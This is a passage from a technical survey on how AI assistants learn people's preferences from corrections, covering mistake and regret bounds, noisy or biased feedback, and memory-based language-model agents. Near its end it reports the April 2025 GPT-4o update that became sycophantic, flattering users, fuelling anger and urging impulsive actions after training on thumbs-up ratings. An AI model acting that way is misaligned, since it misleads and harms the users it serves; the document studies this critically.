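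In all these tasks, the two actions differ in a single consideration, so the answer gives no information about the weights of the others. Real itineraries differ in price, speed and comfort at once, and a choice among many of them gives some information about every weight. Sakaue and colleagues leave open whether a similar lower bound holds when the available actions vary in every direction.

### Order *d* · log(1/ε) mistakes

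In the coin-toss construction, one answer is enough to settle each consideration. Amin and colleagues force more mistakes by also leaving the strength of each preference unknown and using the known goal R to ask about that strength repeatedly.

Suppose the AI does not know how the traveller feels about overnight flights, so the weight θ could be anything from −1 to 1. Each task offers a daytime flight and an overnight flight that is otherwise the same but has a known benefit R, such as a saved hotel bill. The overnight flight is better by θ + R, so the AI should book it if this sum is positive. The opponent sets R so that zero lies exactly in the middle of the sum's possible values. The AI's feedback then gives it no reason to prefer either flight, and the opponent can make either choice wrong. With a tolerance of 0.1, this can happen three times:

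| Benefit R | Flight the AI books | Loss if θ = −0.4 | Remaining range for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | overnight | 0.4 | −1 to −0.1 |
| 0.55 | daytime | 0.15 | −0.45 to −0.1 |
| 0.275 | overnight | 0.125 | −0.45 to −0.375 |

If the AI had chosen differently at any step, another value of θ would have made that choice a mistake. By the end, the range of possible values for θ is too narrow to allow another mistake about overnight flights.

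Each mistake shrinks a range of length *L* to *L*/2 − ε, because the correction also shows that the loss exceeded ε. The opponent can force another mistake as long as half the range is longer than ε. If the range starts at length 2, the number of mistakes the opponent can force per consideration is the largest whole number below log₂(1 + 1/ε). The opponent can repeat this for each of the *d* considerations.

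| | *d* = 10, ε = 0.1 | *d* = 10, ε = 0.01 | *d* = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes forced on any deterministic learner | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Upper limit for the centroid method | 80 | 131 | 161 |

An AI that chooses at random can at best halve the expected number of errors, because the opponent can toss a coin to decide each correct answer. Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for randomised learners by drawing every weight uniformly from −1 to 1. They also show how to turn these two-way choices into tasks with many steps, so the bound applies to an AI that drives a car as well as to one that books flights.

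The centroid method's limit is less than three times the floor in every column, so the remaining gaps mostly concern computation. The ellipsoid method needs much less computation, but its limit exceeds the floor by a factor of order *d*. None of the methods covered so far guarantees both order *d* · log(1/ε) mistakes and a total loss of order √*d*. Dewasurendra's vote guarantees the first at every tolerance and a total loss of order *d*, but it is too slow to use with more than a few unknown quantities.

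### The last errors can come years later

The bounds limit how many errors occur but not when they occur, because both constructions still work if the opponent inserts familiar tasks between the new ones. The AI makes no errors on a repeated task and learns nothing from it, so the next unfamiliar task is exactly as hard as before.

Suppose an assistant books 50 trips a year for a traveller with four considerations: price, speed, comfort and overnight travel. The tolerance is 0.1, so the opponent can force three mistakes on each consideration. For the first four years, the traveller takes only short domestic trips, with no overnight itineraries, and then moves abroad.

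| Trips | Period | The itineraries differ in | New mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | first two months | price, speed, comfort | 9 | 9 |
| 10–209 | next four years | price, speed, comfort | 0 | 9 |
| 210–212 | first weeks abroad | overnight travel | 3 | 12 |
| 213 onwards | all later years | all four | 0 | 12 |

After nine mistakes, the AI's estimates of the first three weights are within 0.0375 of the true values. Any choice that involves only those weights can then fall short of the best option by at most 0.075, so the AI makes no mistakes for four years. At trip 209, it has gone 200 trips without a correction but has learned nothing about overnight travel. The traveller's preferences have not changed, and the theory's assumptions all still hold.

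The centroid method makes at most 32 mistakes with four considerations, so at trip 209 the developer can conclude that at most 23 remain, but cannot tell when they will happen. If the traveller had moved after 40 years, the three mistakes would have happened then.

Some algorithms give a partial warning. In the method of Cai and colleagues, the matrix *H* changes only in directions where the AI has received corrections. At trip 209, its entry for overnight travel would still have its starting value, which a reviewer could notice. But *H* also stays the same if the AI has met a consideration many times and always guessed right, and *H* has no entry for a consideration missing from the feature list.

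### What lowers the floor

These lower bounds apply to an AI that has to act first, on tasks it did not choose, while knowing little about the person. Changing any of these conditions can reduce the unavoidable errors, but each change has a drawback.

**Choosing the questions.** An AI that can ask about invented tasks before it starts work can narrow every range without making a mistake. With ten considerations, the five rounds of questions described earlier (50 yes/no answers) rule out any later loss above 0.1. Amin and colleagues note that the AI can do this by varying only the task environment, without controlling the stated goal R. But the person may judge invented trips less carefully than real ones, and the questions cover a consideration such as overnight flights only if someone thinks to include it.

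Sakaue shows that if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the limit on the total loss grows like log(*d* + 1) instead of √*d*. Increasing the number of considerations, *d*, from 100 to a million multiplies √*d* by 100 but only triples log(*d* + 1). To use this result, the developer has to know the direction of every preference, which is easy for price but not for aisle seats.

Part of this gain is just a change of units. If there is no separate goal R, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no choices. A hundred equal weights of 0.1 add up to 10, so rescaling them to add up to 1 divides every measured loss by ten. The gain is real for people who care strongly about a few things and little about the rest.

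Data from other users can also lower the limit for some users. If the true candidate starts with a share *w* of the total weight, a weighted vote makes at most log₂(1/*w*) mistakes. Suppose the developer uses such data to divide 90% of the weight equally among eight common traveller profiles, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,016 candidates. The limit falls from ten mistakes to three for travellers with a common profile, but rises to 13 for everyone else.

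In smoothed analysis, the tasks include some randomness, so the opponent cannot choose them precisely. Plaut and colleagues explain that a finite VC dimension is then enough for the average loss to approach zero, even if the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

An opponent could force an error on every trip for the traveller with a real-valued limit for upgrades. Now suppose the opponent must choose each price at random, spread over at least a tenth of the possible range. After *k* errors, the AI's remaining range covers at most 2^(−*k*) of the possible range, so the probability that the next price falls inside it is at most 10 × 2^(−*k*). This is below 1 in 1,000 after 14 errors. The expected number of errors over 1,000 trips is therefore at most 15, compared with 1,000 in the worst case.

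Drawing tasks at random does not remove the √*d* floor. If each task tests a randomly chosen coin-toss preference, the AI still has to guess the first time each one comes up. But late errors become less likely. Dewasurendra shows that when tasks come independently from a single distribution, the expected loss on a new task after *m* demonstrations is of order *d*/*m*. A rare consideration can still appear late. If one trip in 1,000 has an overnight option, an assistant that books 50 trips a year will first encounter one after 20 years on average.

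The assumption that tasks are random requires no human effort, but it is hard to verify for future tasks. It also fails if sellers can set prices exactly where the AI is likely to err.

**A margin between the best action and the others.** If the best action is always better than the others by a margin of at least γ, every suboptimal choice adds at least γ to the total loss, so a learner with finite total loss makes only finitely many such choices. Such a margin exists in the case Kitaoka studies, where the actions are lists of bounded whole numbers and there is always a single best one. The overnight-flight argument still applies with γ in place of ε, so the lower bound is of order *d* · log(1/γ).

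Requiring a minimum margin between options may not lower the floor on the total loss at all, because the coin-toss tasks already have a margin of 2/√*d*, or 0.2 for 100 considerations. A required margin of 0.5 does restrict the opponent who sets these tasks, because each tested weight must then be at least 0.25 in size. A vector of length 1 can have at most 16 such weights, so the expected loss falls from 10 to 4. However, people are often almost indifferent between two options, and a developer cannot filter out these near-ties without already knowing people's preferences.

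An AI can avoid an error by asking a mentor before it acts. In the coin-toss tasks, *d* queries avoid the entire loss. But an AI that never guesses may have to ask far more often than it would have erred by guessing.

Suppose the traveller's limit for an upgrade is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,000, and the AI asks whenever the remaining candidates disagree. The opponent offers the upgrade at $1,000, then $999, and so on. If the true limit is zero, each answer eliminates only one candidate, so the AI asks 1,000 times. The halving algorithm would make at most nine mistakes. Someone must also be available to answer before each decision. Plaut and colleagues keep queries rare by assuming, among other things, that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones (see "Errors that cannot be undone, and asking a human first").

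### Are worst-case tasks realistic?

A common objection to worst-case analysis is that no real user behaves like the opponent in these proofs. To force 30 mistakes, someone would have to set the benefit of every overnight flight at the exact middle of the AI's uncertainty, then do the same for nine other considerations, whereas ordinary travellers book the trips they need. A developer who used this floor to forecast mistakes would probably predict too many.

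The objection is weaker against the √*d* floor. The tasks in that proof are fixed in advance, and only the traveller's preferences are random. New considerations that come up one at a time will therefore cause the same expected loss, even if nobody intends harm or knows the algorithm.

The only possible objection to the upper limits is that they are looser than a statistical estimate from past tasks. But such an estimate is reliable only if future tasks resemble past ones, and there are several reasons to doubt that they will.

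Some people benefit from the AI's errors. An airline that notices assistants favouring low headline fares can list cheap tickets with expensive baggage, then adjust its offers after seeing which ones sell. The airline does not know each traveller's weights, so it is weaker than the opponent in the overnight-flight proof. But its offers respond to the AI's behaviour, so last year's offers are a poor guide to next year's. Users who deliberately look for an assistant's weaknesses cause the same problem.

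The AI's actions also affect which tasks come next. When the person sees only a single attempt, as in the parking example, they demonstrate from the state where the AI went wrong, and that state depends on the AI's current policy. Amin and colleagues' proof covers this because it holds even when an opponent chooses the starting state.

Worst-case analysis still misses part of the harm the AI can do this way. Plaut and colleagues note that the standard model compares the AI with the best policy on the same sequence of inputs. If a bad booking leaves the traveller stranded at midnight, the loss on the next task measures only how well the AI chooses among the hotels that still have rooms. The regret includes the harm of being stranded only if the loss on the original booking included it.

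Finally, the way people use a system can change without anyone trying to cause errors, as when the traveller moved abroad. After 200 trips without a mistake, a standard 95% confidence limit would put the error rate below about 1.5%. At that rate, mistakes on all of the next three trips would have about a three-in-a-million chance. The worst-case limit allowed for 23 more mistakes, far more than the three that occurred, but the statistical estimate made those three seem extremely unlikely.

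## Noisy, mistaken, manipulated and changing human feedback

The bounds so far assume that people correct the AI accurately and want the same things throughout. Real travellers misclick, settle for a good-enough itinerary, misjudge what they will enjoy and change their minds. Occasional slips add only a limited amount to the total loss. If people answer at random when two options are nearly equal, the total loss can grow with the number of tasks. A bias that affects every choice may be impossible to detect from the choices alone.

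### Corrections that only improve on the AI's choice

Suppose the assistant books itinerary A from the first example, which is worth 0.40 to the traveller. The traveller skims the alternatives and switches to B, worth 0.66, without noticing C, worth 0.67. This is an example of coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims studied in 2012, where the person improves on the AI's action but does not have to find the best one.

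The bounds on total loss by Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues still hold, because their proofs require only that the demonstrated action be at least as good as the AI's. The limit of 12.75√*d* now applies to the shortfall against what the traveller actually booked. For this trip, that shortfall is 0.26 instead of 0.27. The centroid method's mistake bound also still applies, as a limit on the number of corrections that improve the outcome by more than ε.

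This standard can be very low. If a traveller never changes a booking, the measured shortfall is zero, however bad the bookings are. A bound against the best option requires an assumption about how much each correction recovers. If the traveller corrects every suboptimal booking and each correction recovers at least a quarter of the loss, the total loss is at most four times the original bound, or 510 for 100 considerations.

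### Restarting after a contradiction

A single wrong correction can break a method that deletes candidates. Suppose the traveller will pay up to $600 for a direct flight but accidentally taps "decline" when the assistant offers one at $500. The assistant deletes every limit of $500 or more, including the true one. When the traveller later accepts a direct flight at $550, no candidate fits both answers, so the assistant has no estimate to act on.

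Oki and Sakaue use such contradictions to detect errors. In the earlier museum example, the assistant can draw an arrow from the better museum to the worse one for each pair it has learned to rank. If every choice is correct, the arrows cannot form a loop, because a loop would make a museum better than itself. When a loop appears, the assistant erases all the arrows and starts again.

Suppose the traveller ranks museum 1 above museum 2 and museum 2 above museum 3, but one day picks 3 over 2 by mistake. The assistant draws a wrong arrow between 2 and 3, and nothing contradicts it yet. The next choice, between 1 and 2, goes well because the wrong arrow doesn't affect it. The arrows form a loop only when the traveller later picks 2 over 3.

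Every restart requires at least one wrong choice, so *C* wrong choices cause at most *C* restarts. Between restarts, the earlier volume argument still applies, because it needs only some ranking that fits all the arrows, not the true one. The total number of disagreements is therefore of order (*C* + 1) · *d* · log *d*, and the AI does not need to know *C*. With ten museums, the AI can disagree with the traveller's choice at most 32 times before a loop appears, plus once when the loop closes. Five wrong choices therefore allow at most 197 disagreements (5 × 33 + 32). The AI can also make up to five mistakes by matching the traveller's wrong choices.

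A restart discards correct information along with the error. The method also assumes that the traveller values no two museums equally. A traveller who values museums 2 and 3 equally may pick 2 one day and 3 another, which creates a loop even though neither choice was wrong.

### Recovering without a restart

The metric methods never delete a candidate, so if a wrong correction pushes the estimate away from the true weights θ*, later corrections can bring it back. The damage depends on how bad the person's choices are, not just on how many are wrong. Let *D* be the person's total suboptimality, the sum over all tasks of the gap between the best action and the one the person demonstrated.

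Cai and colleagues show that wrong corrections increase the loss by an amount proportional to their total size, but the developer must set the algorithm's step size using an upper limit on that total. The steps shrink so quickly that the estimate can move only a limited total distance. If the errors exceed the assumed limit, an opponent can push the estimate too far away for it ever to return. The loss then grows in proportion to *T*, even if the opponent answers honestly from then on.

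Revocation removes this weakness, because old stretches of the metric stop shortening the steps. Gupta and colleagues sketch an extension of their proof in which the total loss is of order √*d* + *D*, with no need to know *D*. Carrying the constants through their argument, with a rescaling that Sakaue supplies, gives

total loss against the best action ≤ 12.75√*d* + 3*D*.

With 100 considerations and a total suboptimality of 50, the limit rises from 128 to 278. The proof does not depend on why the choices were wrong, so the limit applies whether a tired traveller or a malicious user of the account made them.

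Sakaue proved a sharper bound in November 2026 for a different standard, the actions the person took. The AI's total shortfall compared with those actions is at most of order √*d* + *d*^(1/4) · √*D*. Because the algorithm is not given *D*, it mixes the estimates of several learners (20 after a million tasks), each tuned to a different level of error.

If there are 100 considerations and a traveller's million bookings fall short of the best by 0.01 on average, *D* is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the bound on the AI's shortfall against the traveller is then about 326, or 0.0003 per booking. An earlier bound by Sakaue and colleagues, of order *d* · log *T* + √(*D* · *d* · log *T*), gives about 5,100.

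So an AI can do almost as well as an imperfect person, but it cannot be sure of doing better. Measured against the best action, the AI's loss also includes *D* itself, and Sakaue proves that no learner can avoid this. Suppose every trip offers an early, a midday and a late flight, with feature values of −1, 0 and 1, and the traveller always takes the midday one. The weight on this feature could be 1 or −1, so the traveller may prefer late flights or early ones. The AI sees the same choices in both cases, so it must behave the same way for both kinds of traveller. If it books the late flight, it loses 0 with one and 2 with the other, and if it books midday, it loses 1 with each. The average over the two is always 1 per trip, so over *T* trips the expected total loss for at least one of them is at least *T*, which equals *D*.

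### Answers that are wrong at a fixed rate

In contextual search, the number-guessing problem from earlier sections, the AI might estimate what an upgrade is worth to the traveller, who replies that the estimate is too high or too low. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the true value. Suppose the traveller sometimes taps the wrong button, so that each reply is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others.

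Sakaue shows that the expected total error stays finite over any number of tasks, at a level of order

√*d* / (1 − 2*p*)².

The AI does not need to know *p*. Wrong replies multiply the noiseless bound by 1/0.64, or about 1.6, when *p* = 0.1, and by 25 when *p* = 0.4. Four times as many wrong replies make the bound 16 times larger because the AI learns from the margin by which correct replies outnumber wrong ones. The best previous bound that did not depend on *T* was of order *d*²⁵, which is 10²⁵ for ten considerations.

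The proof follows from the bound for suboptimal people. Let *E* be the total error. Count each error as positive if the reply was correct and negative if it was wrong. The expected signed total is then (1 − 2*p*) · *E*. The earlier bound limits this signed total to order √*d* + *d*^(1/4) · √*N*, where *N* is the total size of the errors with wrong replies. Since *N* cannot exceed *E*,

(1 − 2*p*) · *E* ≤ constant × (√*d* + *d*^(1/4) · √*E*).

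The left side grows faster with *E* than the right side, so the inequality fails once *E* is much larger than √*d* / (1 − 2*p*)².

No learner can improve on this rate. An opponent can return to the coin-toss preferences from the previous section and ask about each one many times in a row. The AI needs on the order of 1/(1 − 2*p*)² replies to tell which way a preference points, and until then it keeps making errors of about 1/√*d*. Summing these errors over all *d* preferences gives the same expression as the upper bound.

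### Comparisons between nearly equal options

A fixed error rate describes misclicks well, but people also make errors because two options are hard to tell apart. Developers often train reward models, which predict how much people will like an AI's answers, with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that an option whose value is higher by Δ wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), so people choose almost at random when the values are almost equal.

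The table compares this with a fixed error rate of 40%. It uses the rule that finding the better of two options takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*p*)² comparisons, where *p* is the share of wrong answers. The loss is what the AI would incur by using the worse option until it finds the better one.

| Gap in value | Correct answers, Bradley–Terry | Comparisons needed | Loss | Comparisons needed at 40% wrong | Loss |
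|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 | 40 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 40,000 | 400 | 25 | 0.25 |

With a fixed error rate, smaller gaps cause smaller losses, so the losses at ever finer levels of precision add up to a finite total. Under Bradley–Terry, however, halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons the AI needs, so the total loss doubles. An opponent who knows the horizon can set the gap at about 2/√*T*, which is just too small for the AI to detect in *T* comparisons, and the total loss can then reach about 2√*T*. Each loss is tiny, so with a tolerance of 0.05, none of the 40,000 tasks in the last row would count as a mistake.

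Theorists study this problem as a dueling bandit, a model that Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009. In each round the learner shows a person two actions and observes only which one the person picks. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines the regret of a round as the sum of the probabilities that the best action would beat each of the two, minus 1. If the best action would beat each with probability 0.6, the regret is 0.2. If both actions are the best one, the regret is zero. The learner therefore incurs regret for showing a poor alternative, even if the person does not choose it.

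The best possible regret in such problems typically grows with √*T*. Saha, Theobald and Efroni, in *Dueling in the Dark*, give an efficient algorithm for weighted sums of *d* features with regret of order *d*√*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features and a million tasks, this is 0.1 per task, ignoring constants. Collecting *B* comparisons per round divides the bound by √*B*, but only until *B* reaches *d*, so 25 comparisons per round lower the figure to 0.02, and 100 or more lower it to 0.01.

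Asking for scores instead of comparisons does not remove the dependence on *T* if the scores are noisy. Sakaue and colleagues cite a lower bound of order *d*√*T* for learning a weighted sum of features from noisy reports of its value.

#### People who gradually learn what they like

People often become better judges of their own tastes with experience, which might make them easier to learn from than an opponent who keeps lying. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea with a mathematical model in which the person misperceives the difference in value between the two options on task *t* by at most a constant times *t*^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. The errors can favor either option, but their maximum size shrinks over time if ρ is below 1.

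The regret can provably still be as large as order *d* · max(√*T*, *T*^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ. With ρ = 0.75, the person's misperception has fallen to about 0.03 by the millionth task, ignoring the constant. But it can still hide differences of 0.03 between actions, and losing that much on each of a million tasks adds up to about 30,000. If ρ is at most 0.5, the person improves fast enough that these errors add no more regret than ordinary comparison noise.

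Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if it knows ρ. Their analysis covers actions that vary continuously and preferences with a single peak, such as a favourite room temperature. Earlier research on fake clicks and malicious users, who can reverse an answer, found lower bounds of the same order. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but assuming that people improve has not so far produced a better guarantee.

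### Biases that look like preferences

Errors that always point the same way are harder to correct than random ones. Suppose the traveller's true weights are those in the first example, where speed matters most, but the price stands out so much on the booking page that the traveller always chooses as if the weights were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The traveller then books itinerary A every time, although it is worth 0.27 less than C by the true weights. The assistant learns to book A and receives no corrections, and each further booking strengthens the evidence for the wrong weights. Its regret is zero when measured against the traveller's own choices, but the loss measured by the true weights reaches 27 after 100 trips.

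The assistant cannot find the bias by studying the bookings more carefully. Armstrong and Mindermann made the general argument in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, perhaps badly. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same actions. The traveller who always books A may want cheap flights and choose well, may want expensive flights and choose as badly as possible, or may want nothing in particular and book A out of habit.

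Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because such absurd explanations are among the simplest. Each takes only slightly more information to state than the behaviour itself. A realistic account of someone's values and biases includes more than is needed to reproduce what they do, so an AI that prefers simple explanations may well reject it.

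Under this result, biases can still be learned, but only with an assumption that we cannot get from behaviour alone. Assuming that people choose almost perfectly rules out the traveller who wants expensive flights, but it leaves the price bias in place. Another option is to study people on tasks where we already know what they want. A chess player is trying to win, so we can recognise a blunder and learn what kinds of blunder the player makes. In 2019, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this approach with simulated people, learning the planner from tasks with known rewards. The approach depends on the same biases appearing when the rewards are unknown.

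The assistant could also ask after each trip whether the traveller would book it again. That would expose the price bias if the traveller judges trips more accurately in hindsight than on the booking page. This assumption is often reasonable, but a developer has to make it explicitly, because answers about past trips are also behaviour and can be biased too.

### Preferences that change

If the traveller's preferences change, the AI may have to repeat errors it made while learning the old ones. An opponent can choose new preferences by coin toss at each change and present the *d* test tasks again. With *K* changes, every learner has an expected total loss of at least (*K* + 1) · √*d*. If the traveller announces each change, the AI can restart the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues and keep the total below 12.75 · (*K* + 1) · √*d*. For 100 considerations and ten successive sets of preferences,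 the best possible guarantee therefore lies between 100 and 1,275. If preferences never stop changing, no finite limit on total loss can hold for all time.

People rarely announce such changes. In the museum setting, Oki and Sakaue's restart rule also works when they don't, although the theorem concerns wrong choices. If the traveller always chooses correctly by current preferences, a loop can appear only if the ranking has changed since the last restart. So *K* changes cause at most *K* restarts, and with ten museums the AI makes at most 33*K* + 32 mistakes. The AI may keep some outdated arrows for a long time, but only while they do not affect its choices.

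For other action sets, a small change to the gradient-descent proof gives a weaker bound. Let *P* be the total distance that the true weights move within the unit ball. If the algorithm also keeps its estimate inside the ball, moving θ* by a small distance increases the squared distance to the estimate by at most four times that distance. With the best fixed step size, this gives

total loss ≤ 2 · √(*T* · (1 + 4*P*)).

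Over 1,000 trips, the limit is 63 for fixed preferences and 110 for preferences that drift by a total of 0.5. The developer needs estimates of both *T* and *P* to choose that step size. When preferences change completely every *d* tasks, the lower bound of (*K* + 1) · √*d* grows at the same rate as this upper bound, so no method could do much better in that case.

Some published guarantees allow preferences to change on every task but compare the AI with a less demanding standard. Saha and colleagues' bound covers adversarial preferences, and regret in that kind of problem compares the AI's choices with the best single action in hindsight. If a traveller wants a window seat in winter and an aisle seat in summer, the best single choice is wrong for half the year, so an assistant could satisfy the bound and still disappoint the traveller on every other trip.

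None of these measures accounts for why preferences change. Suppose an assistant keeps booking cramped flights until the traveller stops minding them. The assistant's measured loss falls, although the flights are no better. Measuring loss against the traveller's original preferences would still count those flights as losses, but it would also penalise an assistant for respecting a genuine change of mind. The mathematics works with either original or current preferences and gives no reason to prefer one.

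### People who disagree or misreport

When several people share an assistant, there may be no single set of weights for it to learn. Sakaue's bound for imperfect demonstrations is useful here because it holds for every weight vector at once, including those that fit the choices poorly, so each person can apply it using their own weights.

Suppose two partners take turns choosing trips, and each loses 0.2 whenever the other chooses. Each then loses 0.1 per trip on average. The bound guarantees that the assistant's average loss for each partner is at most 0.1 plus a term that shrinks like 1/√*T*, so in the long run neither does worse than by taking turns. But there may be an itinerary that both like almost as much as their own favourite, and the assistant can meet the bound without finding it.

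Majority voting can worsen the performance of a method that looks for contradictions. Suppose three colleagues rank museums 1, 2 and 3 in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. By majority vote, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Oki and Sakaue's assistant would find this loop and restart, even though everyone voted honestly. If the same three majority results keep coming up, it will restart repeatedly, and any fixed ranking it uses will be wrong on at least one of them.

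People may also deliberately misreport their preferences if they know how the assistant combines their answers. Suppose three colleagues want hotel budgets of $100, $120 and $200 a night, and the assistant uses the average, $140. The third colleague can raise the average to $200 by reporting $380. If the assistant uses the median instead, the budget is $120, and none of the three can bring it closer to what they want by lying.

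The median works because each colleague has one preferred amount and likes a budget less the further it is from that amount. Choices among itineraries with different prices, speeds and levels of comfort usually lack this structure. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any order, people can sometimes gain by misreporting under any deterministic voting rule, unless one person decides every outcome. The corruption bounds still limit the damage if misreports are few or small. If someone exaggerates on every trip, *D* grows with *T*, and so does the limit on the total loss.

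## Language models that learn from users: evidence and assumptions

A language model can learn from its users in two ways. The software around it can store notes about each user and show the notes to the model later, or the developer can train the model's weights on users' reactions. In the proofs, every error changes the AI's estimate of the user's preferences, and the AI then acts on the new estimate. Language models often fail to update their estimate or to act on the update, and the feedback they receive can reward behaviour that harms the user.

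### Notes about the user

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works much like the travel assistant. It looks up its notes on the user, asks a question if the notes do not make clear what the user wants, acts, and rewrites the notes if the user objects. Every wrong action counts as one error.

In their theory, preferences can change up to *K* times. If the agent corrects its notes after the first error following each change, it makes at most *K* errors on requests that its notes seem to settle. Without corrections after the fact, it can err on a constant share of all tasks, because it has no way to tell that its notes are out of date. For ambiguous requests, each question with *m* equally likely answers divides the chance of error by *m*. If 100 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, asking two four-way questions about each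 leaves about six expected errors. Reducing that number below one takes four questions each, or 400 in all.

The limit of *K* errors is optimistic because it assumes one correction repairs everything a change has affected. The simulated users in the experiments have a usual choice and a list of exceptions, such as herbal tea instead of coffee when drowsy. If ten unrelated preferences change at once, the agent may need ten corrections.

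Liang and colleagues tested the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, with 40 simulated users who gave a robot household tasks and 20 who shopped online. For each user, the agent went through 30 or 45 practice tasks several times with feedback, then took a test on new tasks without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agent practised and took a test again. The table gives the percentage of test tasks it got right.

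| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed | Shopping, original | Shopping, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after preferences changed than an agent with no memory. Once it had notes, it no longer detected any ambiguity, so it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated information. Agents that learned from corrections recovered, and the agent that both asked questions and learned from corrections had the lowest cumulative error during practice. Preferences therefore do not have to stay fixed, provided that someone keeps correcting the agent.

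Even the best agent failed on about 30% of the new household tasks. This is consistent with a mistake bound, which allows errors to come late. But the conditions favoured the agent, because the simulated users objected to every error and, in the shopping tasks, said which feature made the product unacceptable. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, though better reasoning alone cannot supply a preference missing from the notes.

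More recent evidence suggests that a model can have the right preference in memory and still fail to act on it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on preferences about how a user wants to be helped. Systems that search past notes did no better than having no memory, partly because they often failed to retrieve a relevant preference they had stored. A system that keeps its notes in files did better and tracked changes in preferences more closely, but it also applied preferences where they did not belong. Even when given the correct preference, the model often kept to its default way of interacting.

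This violates an assumption behind almost every proof in the earlier sections, that the AI acts on its estimate. Under that assumption, an error shows that the estimate was wrong. If the estimate was right but the model didn't use it, the correction adds no new information and the same error can recur indefinitely. An assistant that fails to use a stored preference on 5% of tasks could make 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and 50,000 in a million. *TellOnce* (2026) addresses part of this problem for coding agents by turning each correction into a rule with a stated scope, which later corrections can revise.

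### Edits to a model's drafts

When someone asks a model for an email and rewrites part of the draft, the edit is a by-product of work they needed to do anyway. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an edit provides three kinds of feedback. The final text is a demonstration, the pair of texts is a comparison in which the user prefers the edited version, and the amount of editing is a penalty on the draft. Training on different kinds of feedback can lead to different results. If users fix only the worst sentence, a model trained to imitate their final texts will learn to write mediocre emails, but the comparison will still correctly show that users prefer the edited version to the draft.

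Misra and colleagues count the small pieces of text that the user inserts, deletes or replaces, and aim to minimise the total over the deployment. They first train several models on past edits, using different kinds of feedback. During deployment, the system takes each model's average number of edits so far, subtracts a bonus that is larger for models it has rarely tried, and uses the model with the lowest result. In two domains with simulated users, this combination did better across a range of settings than methods that used one kind of feedback.

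The regret analysis assumes, for example, that if the ideal model would write a formal greeting three times as often as a casual one, users change casual greetings to formal ones exactly three times as often as the reverse. It also assumes that users have some chance of producing the best possible text from any draft. Both assumptions are plausible as rough descriptions. The analysis further requires requests to come independently from one distribution, so the result does not cover task sequences chosen by an adversary. Regret is measured against a model that balances keeping edits small with staying close to the original model, so even zero regret can leave the user with plenty to edit.

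Edits come closer than most everyday feedback to the informative corrections that the theory needs, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of loss. Correcting a flight date may take one keystroke, while fixing a less serious problem with a message's tone may take fifty. If the user doesn't notice the wrong date, they make no edit and the system records zero loss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

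Ratings contain less information than edits, but they are easier to collect from millions of people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

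OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each, it trained the model on examples of ideal responses, then used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

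Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

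Most of the test results before release were misleading. Automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to launch.

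The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from usage and feedback, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch decision wrong and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

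The episode shows that real users can prefer a version of a model that its developer judges to be worse for them, and that a larger sample of the same ratings would not have revealed the problem. It does not test the regret bounds directly, because OpenAI trained one model for everyone on pooled data, and its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was only one of several changes.

### Ratings from people who can be influenced

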